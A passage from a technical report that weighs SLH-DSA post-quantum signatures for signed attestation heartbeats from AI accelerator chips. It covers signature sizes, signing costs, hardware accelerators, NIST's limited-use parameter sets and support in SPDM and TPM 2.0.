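A chip without a random number generator can leave out the random number in the first step of signing. However, NIST includes the random number by default and recommends it wherever someone might learn secrets by measuring the device's power use or other physical behavior. That recommendation applies to a chip in its owner's building, because the owner could take such measurements.

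The length of the signature in bytes is

n × (1 + k × (a + 1) + h + d × len)

where n is the length of a hash. The 1 stands for the randomizer. The few-time key has k trees of height a, and each contributes one secret value and a path of a hashes. The hypertree has d layers with a combined height of h, so the authentication paths take h hashes in total. Each layer also contributes a one-time signature of len values, where len is 2n + 3.

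For 128s, this gives

16 × (1 + 14 × 13 + 63 + 7 × 35) = 16 × 491 = 7,856 bytes.

The fast version, 128f, has 22 layers of trees with only 8 leaves each, and a few-time key with 33 trees of 64 leaves:

16 × (1 + 33 × 7 + 66 + 22 × 35) = 16 × 1,068 = 17,088 bytes.

The extra layers account for most of the difference in signature size. One-time signatures take up 3,920 bytes in 128s and 12,320 bytes in 128f, while the authentication paths are almost the same length in both.

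The table lists all the security levels in FIPS 205. Each row covers two parameter sets of the same sizes, one using SHA-2 and one using SHAKE. The hash counts come from Saarinen's *Accelerating SLH-DSA by Two Orders of Magnitude with a Single Hash Unit*, with the varying part averaged over 2,000 runs.

| Set | Security category | Hypertree (layers × leaves per tree) | Public key | Signature | Hash calls to sign | Hash calls to verify |
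|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128s | 1 | 7 × 512 | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | 2,185,944 | 2,126 |
| 128f | 1 | 22 × 8 | 32 bytes | 17,088 bytes | 104,926 | 6,196 |
| 192s | 3 | 7 × 512 | 48 bytes | 16,224 bytes | 3,766,875 | 3,061 |
| 192f | 3 | 22 × 8 | 48 bytes | 35,664 bytes | 168,865 | 8,974 |
| 256s | 5 | 8 × 256 | 64 bytes | 29,792 bytes | 3,280,354 | 4,449 |
| 256f | 5 | 17 × 16 | 64 bytes | 49,856 bytes | 345,329 | 9,035 |

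Categories 1, 3 and 5 mean that breaking the scheme should take at least as much work as breaking a block cipher with a 128-, 192- or 256-bit key, respectively. The choice of category affects how SLH-DSA compares with LMS. The two-layer LMS key suggested for the accelerator has 1,972-byte signatures, about a quarter as long as 128s signatures, but it uses 24-byte hashes. The SLH-DSA set with 24-byte hashes is 192s, and its signatures are eight times as long as the LMS ones.

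### Why signing takes millions of hashes

Most of the computation is for the authentication paths. The highest hash in a path is computed from half of the tree's leaves, the next from a quarter, and so on, so the chip has to compute every leaf in the tree to produce a path of nine hashes.

In 128s, a leaf takes 35 calls to derive the secret values, 35 × 15 = 525 chain steps and one call to combine the chain ends, or 561 in total. A tree has 512 leaves, and joining them takes another 511 calls:

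512 × 561 + 511 = 287,743.

The seven trees on the way to the root therefore take 2,014,201 calls. The few-time key's 14 trees add only 172,018, because each of their leaves takes two calls instead of 561. Three more calls process the heartbeat and combine the few-time roots, for a total of 2,186,222. *Smaller SLH-DSA* (Dang, 2025), a NIST presentation, gives the same total and puts the signing time at about 645 million processor cycles, or 0.2 seconds on a 3.1 GHz Intel Xeon server processor.

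A stateful signer avoids nearly all of this work because its next leaf is beside the last one, in a tree it has already built. With the two-layer LMS key, signing a heartbeat takes about 10,000 hashes on average, including its share of building the next lower tree. An SLH-DSA signer uses a random position in the hypertree for every signature, so it almost never returns to the same bottom tree.

The fast version, 128f, saves work in signing by using short trees. Its 22 trees have 176 leaves in total, compared with 3,584 in the seven trees of 128s, and signing takes about 21 times fewer hash calls. Verification takes about three times as many calls for 128f as for 128s, because the verifier never builds a whole tree and its work depends mainly on the number of one-time signatures.

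### Signing times on different processors

*Assessing the Impact of Post-Quantum Digital Signature Algorithms on Blockchains* (Schemitt, da Silva and colleagues, 2025) timed SLH-DSA on an Apple M1 laptop, averaging 10,000 runs of each operation. *AMORT-V1* timed 128f on a Raspberry Pi 5. Both used liboqs. For microcontrollers, Saarinen uses pqm4, a public benchmark collection, for the number of cycles per hash call on an Arm Cortex-M4, a common small processor core. Multiplying by the number of calls gives 7.5 billion cycles for 128s with SHA-2. The table converts this to seconds at an assumed 100 MHz. Its last two rows refer to SLotH, Saarinen's hardware accelerator.

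| Processor | Clock | Library or design | 128s | 128f | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon E3-1220 | 3.1 GHz | SPHINCS+ submission, SHA-2 | 0.2 s | not given | Dang |
| Apple M1 | 3.2 GHz (nominal) | liboqs 0.12.0, SHA-2 | 302 ms | 14.5 ms | Schemitt and colleagues |
| Apple M1 | 3.2 GHz (nominal) | liboqs 0.12.0, SHAKE | 556 ms | 26.6 ms | Schemitt and colleagues |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | 2.4 GHz | liboqs | not given | 31.52 ms | *AMORT-V1* |
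| Cortex-M4 | 100 MHz (assumed) | pqm4, SHA-2 | 75 s | 3.8 s | Saarinen |
| Cortex-M4 | 100 MHz (assumed) | pqm4, SHAKE | 291 s | 15 s | Saarinen |
| SLotH accelerator | 250 MHz | SHAKE | 0.41 s | 20 ms | Saarinen |
| SLotH accelerator | 250 MHz | SHA-2 | 0.76 s | 37 ms | Saarinen |

Hash counts give good estimates of the missing entries. On the M1, 128s takes 20.9 times as long as 128f, which is almost exactly the ratio of their hash calls. The Raspberry Pi 5 should therefore take about 0.66 seconds to produce a 128s signature.

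On the same Raspberry Pi, liboqs makes an ML-DSA-65 signature in 0.255 milliseconds, 124 times faster than 128f. With OpenSSL, the same ML-DSA signature takes 1.502 milliseconds, which reduces the ratio to 21. SLH-DSA's signing time is steadier. Its slowest 1% of signatures took at least 31.60 milliseconds, barely above the median, while the slowest 1% of ML-DSA signatures took more than three times the ML-DSA median. A designer can therefore schedule SLH-DSA heartbeats with little slack.

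*Comparative Performance Analysis of NIST PQC Standards* (2026) calls SLH-DSA signing prohibitively slow on low-power microcontrollers. In *Energy Consumption of Post-Quantum Cryptography on Constrained and General-Purpose Architectures*, Gillot, Buchanan and Tehrani (2026) measured the power drawn by seven Raspberry Pi models running OpenSSL 3.5. They advise against SLH-DSA signing on constrained hardware, and found that it used up to 243% more energy on 32-bit boards than on equivalent 64-bit ones.

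Energy is a reasonable concern for a battery-powered sensor but hardly for an AI accelerator. An accelerator that draws 700 watts uses 42,000 joules a minute, and a signing processor that draws an extra watt for one second adds one joule. The speed warning applies to the accelerator only if a plain microcontroller does the signing. A Cortex-M4 at 100 MHz would take more than a minute to sign each heartbeat with 128s, so it would fall further behind with each one. With 128f and SHA-2, it would spend less than four seconds of each minute signing.

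### Hardware accelerators

According to Saarinen, adding a general-purpose hashing circuit to a chip makes SLH-DSA about ten times faster than running it in software on a microcontroller. The circuit still sits idle much of the time while the processor prepares the next input. Preparing an input can take longer than hashing it, because SLotH's SHAKE circuit finishes a hash in 24 cycles.

SLotH removes this delay by running whole hash chains in hardware. The processor loads a starting value and a number of steps. The circuit then updates the address, formats each input and feeds each result back in, with at most two extra cycles between hashes. It also keeps the secret seed in a register, so the processor doesn't have to supply it for each of the 182,784 secret values in a 128s signature. SLotH takes about 47 cycles per hash call for 128s with SHAKE, compared with 13,306 on the Cortex-M4.

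Chip designers measure circuit area in gate equivalents, where one gate equivalent is the area of a two-input NAND gate. Saarinen's estimates include a small RISC-V control processor but not its memory.

| Hash circuits | Parameter sets | Area | 128s signature | 128f signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 128s and 128f with SHA-2 | 63,000 gates | 190 million cycles | 9.1 million cycles |
| SHAKE | all six with SHAKE | 73,000 gates | 102 million cycles | 4.9 million cycles |
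| SHA-256, SHA-512 and SHAKE | all twelve | 155,000 gates | as above | as above |

SHA-2 is faster in software, but SHAKE is nearly twice as fast in SLotH hardware. A single SHAKE circuit also covers every security level, while the 192- and 256-bit parameter sets with SHA-2 need both SHA-256 and SHA-512. SHAKE is therefore the better choice for new SLH-DSA hardware, unless the chip already has a fast SHA-256 circuit and the 128-bit sets are enough.

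The prototype has 128 kilobytes of memory for firmware and working data. Firmware for all twelve parameter sets takes 16.4 kilobytes. Signing needs up to about 4 kilobytes of temporary memory, plus space for the signature, so a controller that uses only 128s could work with much less memory.

Saarinen cites an earlier FPGA accelerator that is faster than SLotH but about ten times larger, and considers it better suited to a network appliance. (An FPGA is a chip with reconfigurable circuits, built from small logic blocks called look-up tables.) The survey *Post-Quantum Cryptography and Quantum-Safe Security* (2025) describes a compact design, SPHINCSLET, that uses 10,800 look-up tables for 128s with SHAKE. SLotH uses 8,605 with the SHAKE circuit alone and 14,428 with all three circuits.

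OpenTitan, an open-source design for the security processor that starts a chip's chain of trust, supports SPHINCS+ only for verification. Saarinen compares SLotH with a SHA-2 accelerator of similar size for OpenTitan's secure boot. Verifying a 256s signature takes 4.95 million cycles on that accelerator and 0.89 million on SLotH. Both compute a SHA-256 block in 64 cycles, so he attributes the difference to firmware overhead. Hardware that already verifies a chip's SLH-DSA signatures at start-up may not be able to sign at a useful speed.

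Protecting the key from the chip's owner takes more area. Saarinen showed experimentally that SLH-DSA quickly leaks its master secret through side channels when an ordinary processor does the hashing, because every signature uses that secret thousands of times. SLotH offers a protected SHAKE circuit that splits the secret and all intermediate values into three random shares. This circuit, the ordinary SHAKE circuit and the control processor together take about 205,000 gates. SLotH has no protected SHA-2 circuit, which is another reason to choose SHAKE for a chip in a hostile building.

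Even the protected design is tiny compared with an AI accelerator. At four transistors per gate and six per bit of memory, it needs about 7 million transistors, mostly for its 128 kilobytes of memory, while a large accelerator has around 80 billion.

The accelerator's main processor could also sign quickly, because it can compute the chains and trees in parallel. *HERO-Sign* (2025) tunes SPHINCS+ signing for GPUs in this way. But the signing key would then have to enter the part of the chip that runs customers' programs, which a separate signing processor is meant to prevent.

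### Caching the upper trees

Every signature passes through the same top tree, so the chip can store that tree instead of rebuilding it. In 128s, the top tree's 1,022 hashes below the root take about 16 kilobytes. Storing them saves almost all of the 287,743 hash calls for that layer, or 13% of the signing work. On SLotH with SHAKE, signing would take about 0.36 seconds instead of 0.41.

The second layer contains 512 trees. Storing them would take 8.4 megabytes and save another 13% of the work. This may be worthwhile on a server, but most security processors have too little memory for it. The third layer contains 262,144 trees and would take 4.3 gigabytes. The remaining layers are too large to store, so caching can remove at most about a quarter of the work in practice.

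Relative to the memory it uses, caching helps 128f only slightly more. Its trees have 8 leaves, so the top four layers contain 585 trees and fit in 140 kilobytes. Caching them saves 17% of the hash calls, but 128f is already fast enough that few chips would need the saving.

The top tree is also the only tree the chip has to compute to generate a key. A security processor that computes a million hashes a second can create a 128s key in 0.3 seconds. The same processor needs about five minutes for the two-layer LMS key with 32-byte hashes, so SLH-DSA keys are much easier to generate on a production line.

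### The cost to the chip

The next table gives signing time as a share of the interval between heartbeats. A share above 100% means the chip cannot keep up.

| Signing processor | 128s, one a minute | 128f, one a minute | 128s, one a second | 128f, one a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex-M4 at 100 MHz, SHA-2 | 125% | 6.4% | 7,500% | 380% |
| One million hashes a second | 3.6% | 0.2% | 219% | 10% |
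| Raspberry Pi 5 | 1.1% (estimated) | 0.05% | 66% (estimated) | 3.2% |
| SLotH at 250 MHz, SHAKE | 0.7% | 0.03% | 41% | 2.0% |

At one heartbeat a minute, any chip with a reasonable hash circuit can use 128s and be idle most of the time. Computing each signature twice to catch faults would raise the share of time SLotH spends signing from 0.7% to 1.4%. At one heartbeat a second, signing twice would keep the signing processor busy 82% of the time, leaving little for other requests. The designer would then have to use 128f and accept signatures of 17,088 bytes.

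Requests still need a limit, although they no longer use up the key. SLotH can make only about 2.4 signatures a second with 128s, so a modest stream of requests would keep it busy all the time. If heartbeats go to the front of the queue, a flood of requests can delay one by at most 0.4 seconds, the time needed to finish the signature in progress.

A chip that measures all its software again for every heartbeat could spend much longer on that than on a 128f signature. When the Raspberry Pi 5 hashed a complete controller installation of 355 megabytes, the measurement took 392 milliseconds with the files already in memory and 8.35 seconds without. In an earlier study by the *AMORT-V1* group, hash-based signing took 88% to 99% of each attestation's round-trip time, but the software measurement in that study was small.

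### The cost of moving and storing the signatures

At one 128s signature a minute, each accelerator produces 7,856 bytes × 1,440 = 11.3 megabytes of signatures a day. The table extends this to 100,000 accelerators and compares other schemes, counting signatures only.

| Scheme | Signature | One chip, per day | 100,000 chips, per day | 100,000 chips, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMS, heights 15 and 10, 24-byte hashes | 1,972 bytes | 2.8 MB | 0.28 TB | 0.52 PB |
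| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 4.8 MB | 0.48 TB | 0.87 PB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 11.3 MB | 1.1 TB | 2.1 PB |
| SLH-DSA-192s | 16,224 bytes | 23.4 MB | 2.3 TB | 4.3 PB |
| SLH-DSA-128f | 17,088 bytes | 24.6 MB | 2.5 TB | 4.5 PB |

The data-centre network can easily carry this. With 128s, the 100,000 accelerators together send 105 megabits a second. At one heartbeat a second, the total rises to 6.3 gigabits a second, which still fits on a single fast link.

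The connection inside the server may be much slower. A server's management controller often communicates with other components over I²C, a bus that runs at 100,000 bits a second in its standard mode and uses nine bits to transfer each byte. At that speed, a 128s signature takes 0.71 seconds and a 128f signature 1.54 seconds, before any packet headers. Eight accelerators that share the bus and each send a 128s heartbeat every minute would occupy it for 9% of the time, which is tolerable if it carries little else. At one heartbeat a second, a single accelerator would take up 71% of the bus with 128s and overload it with 128f. A faster mode, at 400,000 bits a second, could carry a 128s signature every second from each of five accelerators, but not from eight. The designer should therefore check the path out of the server before choosing 128f to save signing time. The attestation protocol may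 also limit message size and response time.

Verification takes little computing power. On the M1, Schemitt and colleagues measured 0.31 milliseconds for a 128s signature with SHA-2 and 0.87 milliseconds for 128f. If the whole fleet sends 1,667 heartbeats a second, one processor core can verify the 128s signatures in about half its time. SLH-DSA verification also needs fewer hash calls than the suggested type of LMS key, because its hash chains are shorter. A 128s signature takes 2,126 calls, while a two-layer LMS signature with w = 8 and 32-byte hashes takes about 8,700.

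How much the verifier has to store depends on what it must prove later. If it only needs to know that each accelerator is behaving, it can check each signature, keep the report and delete the signature. With 100,000 accelerators each sending one heartbeat a minute, keeping 128s signatures for 30 days would take 34 terabytes. A regulator that may have to show the evidence to a court or treaty partner would want to keep every signature. Five years of them would fill about 86 24-terabyte hard disks before backups, a small expense compared with the accelerators.

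The verifier can shrink this archive because the upper parts of the signatures repeat. Each accelerator's top tree signs only 512 different roots, so the verifier can store those 512 tree signatures once and refer to them. Doing the same for the second layer brings the total saving to about 17%. The lower layers hardly ever repeat, and they do not compress because they consist of hash values.

*Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) considers SLH-DSA suitable for rare, high-assurance signatures but not for signing at high transaction rates. By its calculation, a block of 1,000 transactions would carry 17 megabytes of 128f signatures. That judgment is too strict for heartbeats sent once a minute. A fleet of accelerators produces a hundred times as many signatures every minute as that block contains, but each accelerator makes only one of them, and a single verifier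 can receive and store them all, whereas a blockchain has to distribute its signatures to many computers.

It fits much better at one heartbeat a second. Each accelerator would then produce 679 megabytes of 128s signatures a day, and the fleet 68 terabytes. A full five-year archive would reach 124 petabytes, or over 5,000 of the same disks. Using 128f to reduce the load on the signing processor would more than double the archive's size, and a faster hash circuit would not reduce it.

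## SLH-DSA versions with a signature limit

Much of the size of an SLH-DSA signature comes from supporting up to 2⁶⁴ signatures per key. Kölbl and Philipoom showed in *A note on SPHINCS+ parameter sets* that a lower limit allows shorter signatures and faster verification with no other change to the scheme.

*Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026), NIST's draft of SP 800-230, proposes six parameter sets that limit each key to 2²⁴ signatures, about 16.8 million. The sets are meant for signing firmware, software and certificates, and NIST does not approve them for general use. The comment period ended on 12 June 2026, and NIST had not published a final version by early December. *RecHash* (2026), an October paper on another authentication scheme, still refers to a draft.

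A key limited to 2²⁴ signatures lasts 32 years at one heartbeat a minute, but 194 days at one a second. The accelerator needs an estimated 3,370,275 signatures, including the reserve, which is a fifth of the limit. Signing time is a bigger obstacle for the accelerator than the limit.

### One tall tree instead of seven short ones

The table lists the three sizes in the draft. Each comes in a SHA-2 and a SHAKE version.

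| Set | Security category | Leaves in the tree | Few-time key | Signature | Hash calls to sign | Hash calls to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128-24 | 1 | 2²² | 6 trees of 2²⁴ leaves | 3,856 bytes | 1.45 billion | 311 |
| 192-24 | 3 | 2²¹ | 9 trees of 2²⁵ leaves | 7,752 bytes | 2.03 billion | 526 |
| 256-24 | 5 | 2²¹ | 12 trees of 2²⁵ leaves | 14,944 bytes | 2.33 billion | 602 |

The parameters appear in *slh dsa rls*, a public search tool by Chris Fenner of Google, and in Dang's 2025 presentation of NIST's plans. A comment on the published draft, *An implementation optimization for SP800-230 and different parameter sets designed around that* (Fluhrer, 2026), gives the same signature sizes, so NIST evidently kept the parameters. Dang's slides list the same amount of computation for signing with 192-24 as with 128-24, which looks like a copying error, while Fenner's figure of 2.03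 billion agrees with the parameters.

The 128-24 set replaces the seven layers of 128s with a single tree, so a signature contains one tree signature instead of seven:

| Part of the signature | 128s | 128-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomizer | 16 bytes | 16 bytes |
| Few-time signature | 2,912 bytes | 2,400 bytes |
| One-time signatures | 3,920 bytes | 1,088 bytes |
| Authentication paths above the few-time key | 1,008 bytes | 352 bytes |
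| Total | 7,856 bytes | 3,856 bytes |

The remaining one-time signature uses base-4 digits. It needs 68 chains instead of 35, but each chain has 3 steps instead of 15. The shorter chains and fewer layers together cut verification from 2,214 hash calls to 311, by Dang's count.

The signer pays for this with much more hashing. To find the authentication path, it has to compute all 2²² leaves of the tree, compared with 3,584 leaves in the seven trees of 128s. Each leaf takes 68 calls to derive the secrets, 204 chain steps and one call to combine the chain ends. Joining the leaves adds almost one more call per leaf, so the tree takes

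2²² × 274 ≈ 1,149 million

calls. The six few-time trees take three calls per leaf, or 6 × 3 × 2²⁴ ≈ 302 million. The total is 664 times the cost of a 128s signature. Generating the key requires the same tree, which takes 19 minutes at a million hashes a second.

### How security declines past the limit

A single tree with 2²² leaves holds only 2²² few-time keys, so after 2²⁴ signatures the chip has used each key four times on average. This reuse is safe because the trees within each few-time key are so large.

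Fluhrer and Dang (2024), in *Smaller Sphincs+*, calculate the effect of further signatures. A forgery works only if the false report's digest selects leaves that earlier signatures have revealed. If the few-time key has k trees with t leaves each and has signed g times, the chance of that is

(1 − (1 − 1/t)ᵍ)ᵏ.

For 128-24, a key that has signed four times gives a probability of about (4/2²⁴)⁶ = 2⁻¹³² per try. Some keys will have signed more often by chance, so the average over all keys is higher, at just under 2⁻¹²⁸. This matches the difficulty of attacking the 16-byte hash directly. The next table applies the same formula to larger numbers of signatures.

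| Signatures made | Average uses of each few-time key | Tries to forge a report | Time at one heartbeat a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2²⁴ | 4 | 2¹²⁸ | 194 days |
| 2²⁵ | 8 | 2¹²⁴ | 1.1 years |
| 2²⁶ | 16 | 2¹¹⁹ | 2.1 years |
| 2²⁷ | 32 | 2¹¹³ | 4.3 years |
| 2²⁸ | 64 | 2¹⁰⁸ | 8.5 years |
| 2³⁰ | 256 | 2⁹⁶ | 34 years |

Even if an accelerator exceeded the limit by signing every second for five years, a forger would still need about 2¹¹² tries. The graphics card that computes 2⁴⁰ hashes in seven seconds would take about a million billion years to compute that many. But with LMS or XMSS, reusing a one-time key even once can bring a forgery within reach of that card.

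How quickly security declines past the signature limit depends on the parameters. Fluhrer and Dang compare three sets that are designed for 2²⁰ signatures and have similar signing times. The set with 5,616-byte signatures and 2²⁰ few-time keys falls to 112 bits of security at 3.6 times its limit. The set with 5,808-byte signatures and 2²⁵ few-time keys falls to that level at 16 times its limit, and the set with 6,672-byte signatures and 2²⁸ few-time keys at 108 times. The 128-24 set reaches 112 bits at 9.5 times its limit, or about 160 million signatures.

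In *NIST requests feedback on additional SLH-DSA(Sphincs+) parameter set(s) for standardization* (Dang, 2025), NIST said it favoured parameter sets whose security declines slowly when a key moderately exceeds its signature limit, even if signatures are larger and signing is slower. Jade Philipoom replied for OpenTitan, whose chips verify two or three signatures at every start, that longer signatures would take space from application code and slower verification would delay start-up. She saw little benefit in tolerating 100 times the limit instead of 10, since firmware signing is rare and closely controlled. Ericsson doubted that safety under overuse was critical, because it would treat any breach of the limit as a security incident anyway.

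NIST chose cautiously. Dang considered a set with 3,216-byte signatures, but its security is already down to 118 bits after 2²⁴ signatures. NIST also decided against sets limited to 2¹⁶ signatures, partly because misuse is riskier when the limit is lower. An attesting chip needs the safety margin more than a firmware publisher does, since it signs unattended and other people can make it sign.

### Whether a chip can reach the limit

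Fenner argues in *slh dsa rls* that slow signing tends to enforce the limit by itself. A key that has to last 30 years can sign once every 56 seconds on average. Hardware security modules, the dedicated devices that hold organisations' signing keys, typically compute fewer than a million hashes a second, so they can't sign that fast with 128-24. Dang's slides include a similar estimate for a computer that makes a 128s signature in 0.1 seconds. Making 2²⁴ signatures with 128-24 would take it 2,680 days, even with the tree stored. That is 88 months, or 7.3 years, not the 223 months given in the slides.

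Storing the whole tree would take over 100 megabytes, but Fluhrer found that storing 4 kilobytes works almost as well. The chip stores the 256 nodes eight levels below the root. For each signature, it rebuilds only the part of the tree under one of them, which has 16,384 leaves. This cuts the total from about 1.45 billion hash calls to 307 million. Nearly all the remaining calls are in the few-time trees, which caching doesn't reduce.

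The following estimates scale the 128s signing times given earlier by the number of hash calls. The last row uses Fenner's figure of 10 billion SHA-256 hashes a second for one NVIDIA H100.

| Signing processor | One signature, no cache | One signature, 4 KB cache | Constant signing until 2²⁴, with cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex-M4 at 100 MHz, SHA-2 | 14 hours | 2.9 hours | 5,600 years |
| One million hashes a second | 24 minutes | 5 minutes | 163 years |
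| Raspberry Pi 5 | 7 minutes | 93 seconds | 49 years |
| SLotH at 250 MHz, SHAKE | 4.5 minutes | 58 seconds | 31 years |
| One H100 GPU | 0.15 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 6 days |

No small signing processor in the table could exceed the limit in five years, even under constant requests. But most are also too slow to send a heartbeat every minute. SLotH could barely do it at 58 seconds per signature, and that estimate is probably optimistic because SLotH's main advantage is in hash chains, which the few-time trees don't have. Signing twice to catch faults would take SLotH well over a minute.

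A processor using the cache has to compute at least 5.1 million hashes a second to sign once a minute, and would need about 33 million a second to reach 2²⁴ signatures within five years. At speeds between these two, the accelerator could send its heartbeats but could not physically exhaust the key in that time. This range is narrow, and a designer would have to build the hash circuit to fit it.

The draft requires users to evaluate how fast the signer could sign, but says that caching tree values does not affect the algorithm's security properties. Ericsson pointed out in May 2026 that caching raises the maximum speed and may therefore weaken the assurance that a key stays within its signature limit. It asked NIST to say so in the document.

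According to Fluhrer's figures, a signer that computes 100 million hashes a second would take 7.7 years to reach the limit without a cache, so it would pass an evaluation for a five-year service life. With 4 kilobytes of cached nodes, it would reach the limit in 1.6 years. The evaluation should assume the fastest implementation the hardware could run, including one a later firmware update might install.

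Slow signing offers no protection on a GPU. In *SPHINCS+ Smaller Parameter Sets* (Mattsson, 2025), a forum discussion started by an Ericsson cryptographer, Fenner calculated that a server with eight H100s would pass 2²⁴ signatures in 3.5 days and that security would fall below 112 bits after 34 days. With the tree stored, these times would drop to 18 hours and 7 days. He concluded that no set with a reduced limit should have to withstand runaway signing on such hardware. An AI accelerator is this kind of hardware, so the designer can rely on slow signing only if the key stays in a separate, slower processor.

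### A rough count or a timer

A chip that might be fast enough to reach the limit has to count its signatures, but it doesn't need the exact counter that LMS and XMSS require. PQShield called this a "state-light" setting in its reply to Dang's request. A restored backup or a faulty counter update makes the total slightly wrong but doesn't cause any one-time key to sign two different values.

The accelerator could reserve its count in blocks of 1,024, as a stateful signer reserves leaves. With one restart a week, this would overstate the five-year total by at most 1.6% of the limit. Restoring yesterday's record would make the count 1,440 heartbeats too low, which would have no practical effect on security. An owner who kept resetting the count could make the chip exceed the limit, but would need tens of millions of extra signatures to weaken the key noticeably.

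SLH-DSA chooses leaf positions at random, so the verifier can't use them to check how many signatures a chip has made. Instead, the chip can include its running total in each signed report. A total that falls, or rises much faster than expected from the heartbeat schedule, should prompt an investigation.

A minimum interval between signatures would remove the need for the permanent record. If the chip waits at least 10 seconds after every signature and every restart, it can make at most 15.8 million signatures in five years. That leaves room for five other signatures between one heartbeat and the next. The chip needs only a simple timer, not a trustworthy date. If the owner ran the timer at twice its proper speed, the key's security would fall from 128 bits to about 124.

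Mattsson had worried that a software fault could make an automated system produce a very large number of signatures, and preferred a limit of 2³⁰. After Fenner's calculation, he said that 2²⁴ would probably be enough with an enforced rate limit. Falko Strenzke of the security company MTG said in the same discussion that other standards and regulators would have to settle how users enforce the limit. A chip designer can build the rate-limit timer into the signing processor so that software on the accelerator cannot switch it off.

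### Suitable uses in attestation

These parameter sets are better suited to the signatures that support an attestation than to frequent heartbeats. A manufacturer can use them to sign the firmware that a chip checks at every start, or the certificate for the chip's device key. Such signatures are rare, so the signer can take minutes over each one, and every chip benefits from the short signature and fast verification.

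A chip can also use 128-24 for its own reports if it makes them hourly or daily. At a million hashes a second, signing each report would take the signing processor 24 minutes without a cache and 5 minutes with one. This is too slow for answering a verifier who expects a reply within seconds, or for signing a heartbeat every minute on an ordinary signing processor. In both cases 128s is the practical choice, although its signatures are twice as long.

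Frequent attestation would benefit more from a higher limit and faster signing. Dang's presentation lists a candidate for 2³⁰ signatures with four layers of 256-leaf trees. Its signatures are 4,464 bytes long, 43% shorter than those of 128s, and signing takes 2.07 million hash calls, slightly fewer than 128s needs. At one signature a second, the key would last 34 years. NIST asked for evidence of demand but did not plan to standardize this set, and its April draft contains only the sets with slow signing. However, Moody and Dang invited reviewers to name applications in which the proposed sets would perform unacceptably, and a chip that signs every minute is one.

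## Fitting the signatures into attestation standards, and using a hash-based key to certify a faster one

A chip designer can't choose a signature scheme alone, because the host that requests a report and the verifier that checks it must support it too. Two standards matter most for an accelerator. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) defines how a device in a server proves its identity and firmware to the host. TPM 2.0 defines a security chip that does much the same for the whole server. Both now include post-quantum signatures, but neither offers LMS or XMSS as a built-in option for attestation. A designer can still keep a hash-based key in the chip and use it only to certify a faster key, which then signs the reports.

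### Which signatures SPDM accepts

DMTF, an industry association for hardware-management standards, publishes the *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). The specification describes an exchange between a requester, usually the server's processor or management controller, and a responder, such as an accelerator. The two sides agree on a protocol version, exchange capabilities and choose algorithms. The requester can then fetch the responder's certificates and ask for signed measurements.

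An SPDM device sends a signed report only in response to a request, so the host would have to request one every minute. (SPDM's HEARTBEAT message only keeps a session alive.) The signature covers a hash of the messages exchanged, including a nonce from each side, so a regulator needs a copy of those messages to check the report. The regulator should also supply the requester's nonce, since the host belongs to the chip's owner.

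Version 1.4, from May 2025, lists three sizes of ML-DSA and all twelve parameter sets of SLH-DSA as post-quantum signature options, but not LMS or XMSS. A separate field lets two devices choose an algorithm by its number in another organisation's registry, and DMTF defines no algorithms for that field. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023) added LMS and XMSS, so two cooperating manufacturers could in principle use the field to attest with LMS, although an ordinary host would not support it.

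LMS would fit SPDM poorly even if it had its own algorithm identifier, because the requester decides how often the device signs. The device signs for every authentication challenge, every request for signed measurements and every new session that uses its certificate. However, SPDM requires a device that supports retries to answer a repeated request with an identical response, so the device resends the stored signature and doesn't use another leaf.

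SPDM 1.4 also rules out the common precaution of signing each report with two schemes so that a forger has to break both. The responder selects at most one signature algorithm for a connection, and DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025) confirms that the two sides cannot negotiate a classical and a post-quantum signature together. A device may hold certificates for several algorithms, in separate banks of up to eight slots each, so the host could run the exchange twice, once with each algorithm. The two signatures would cover different nonces and messages, so the verifier would have to require both and compare the measurements itself.

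### Which signatures TPM 2.0 accepts

The Trusted Computing Group, which maintains the TPM standard, announced version 185 of TPM 2.0 in March 2026. The new version adds ML-DSA, including for attestation keys, and ML-KEM, a lattice-based method for agreeing on encryption keys. wolfSSL, which sells a software TPM, reports in its *Full Release Overview* that three new algorithm identifiers and eight new commands support these additions. Neither the announcement nor the overview mentions hash-based signatures.

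A separate profile determines what a PC's TPM must contain. The December 2025 draft of the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025) requires either ML-DSA-65 or ML-DSA-87. LMS, XMSS and SLH-DSA are optional because its table of algorithms omits them. The registry numbers for LMS and XMSS let other specifications refer to them but don't require any TPM to support them. A designer should therefore assume that a TPM cannot attest with a hash-based key unless its manufacturer documents that it can.

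The profile also requires a TPM to have room for a data item of at least 8,500 bytes, enough for the certificate of a large ML-KEM key signed with ML-DSA-87. If the manufacturer signed the same certificate with SLH-DSA-128s, the signature and the 1,568-byte public key alone would take 9,424 bytes, more than the required minimum, but an LMS signature would fit easily.

The Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026) reserves the label "PQC-ready" for TPMs that meet the new profile. A "PQC-upgradeable" TPM doesn't meet it yet but can after a secure update in the field. The update process must itself resist attacks by quantum computers, because otherwise an attacker who could forge the old signatures could install false firmware before the new scheme arrived.

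### Large signatures and slow signing under SPDM

SPDM can carry an SLH-DSA signature of any size, but the device and the host must both support message splitting, which is optional. Each side declares how many bytes it can receive at once, which may be as few as 42, and the largest message it can reassemble. If a response is too large to send at once, the responder returns a reference number instead, and the requester then fetches the response one chunk at a time. Each chunk message has 12 bytes of header, or 16 for the first.

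The table assumes that a signed report contains 500 bytes besides its signature. The 312-byte buffer comes from an example in the specification.

| Signature | Whole response | Messages with a 312-byte buffer | Messages with a 4,096-byte buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 596 bytes | 2 | 1 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,809 bytes | 13 | 1 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 8,356 bytes | 28 | 3 |
| SLH-DSA-128f | 17,588 bytes | 59 | 5 |
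| SLH-DSA-256f | 50,356 bytes | 168 | 13 |

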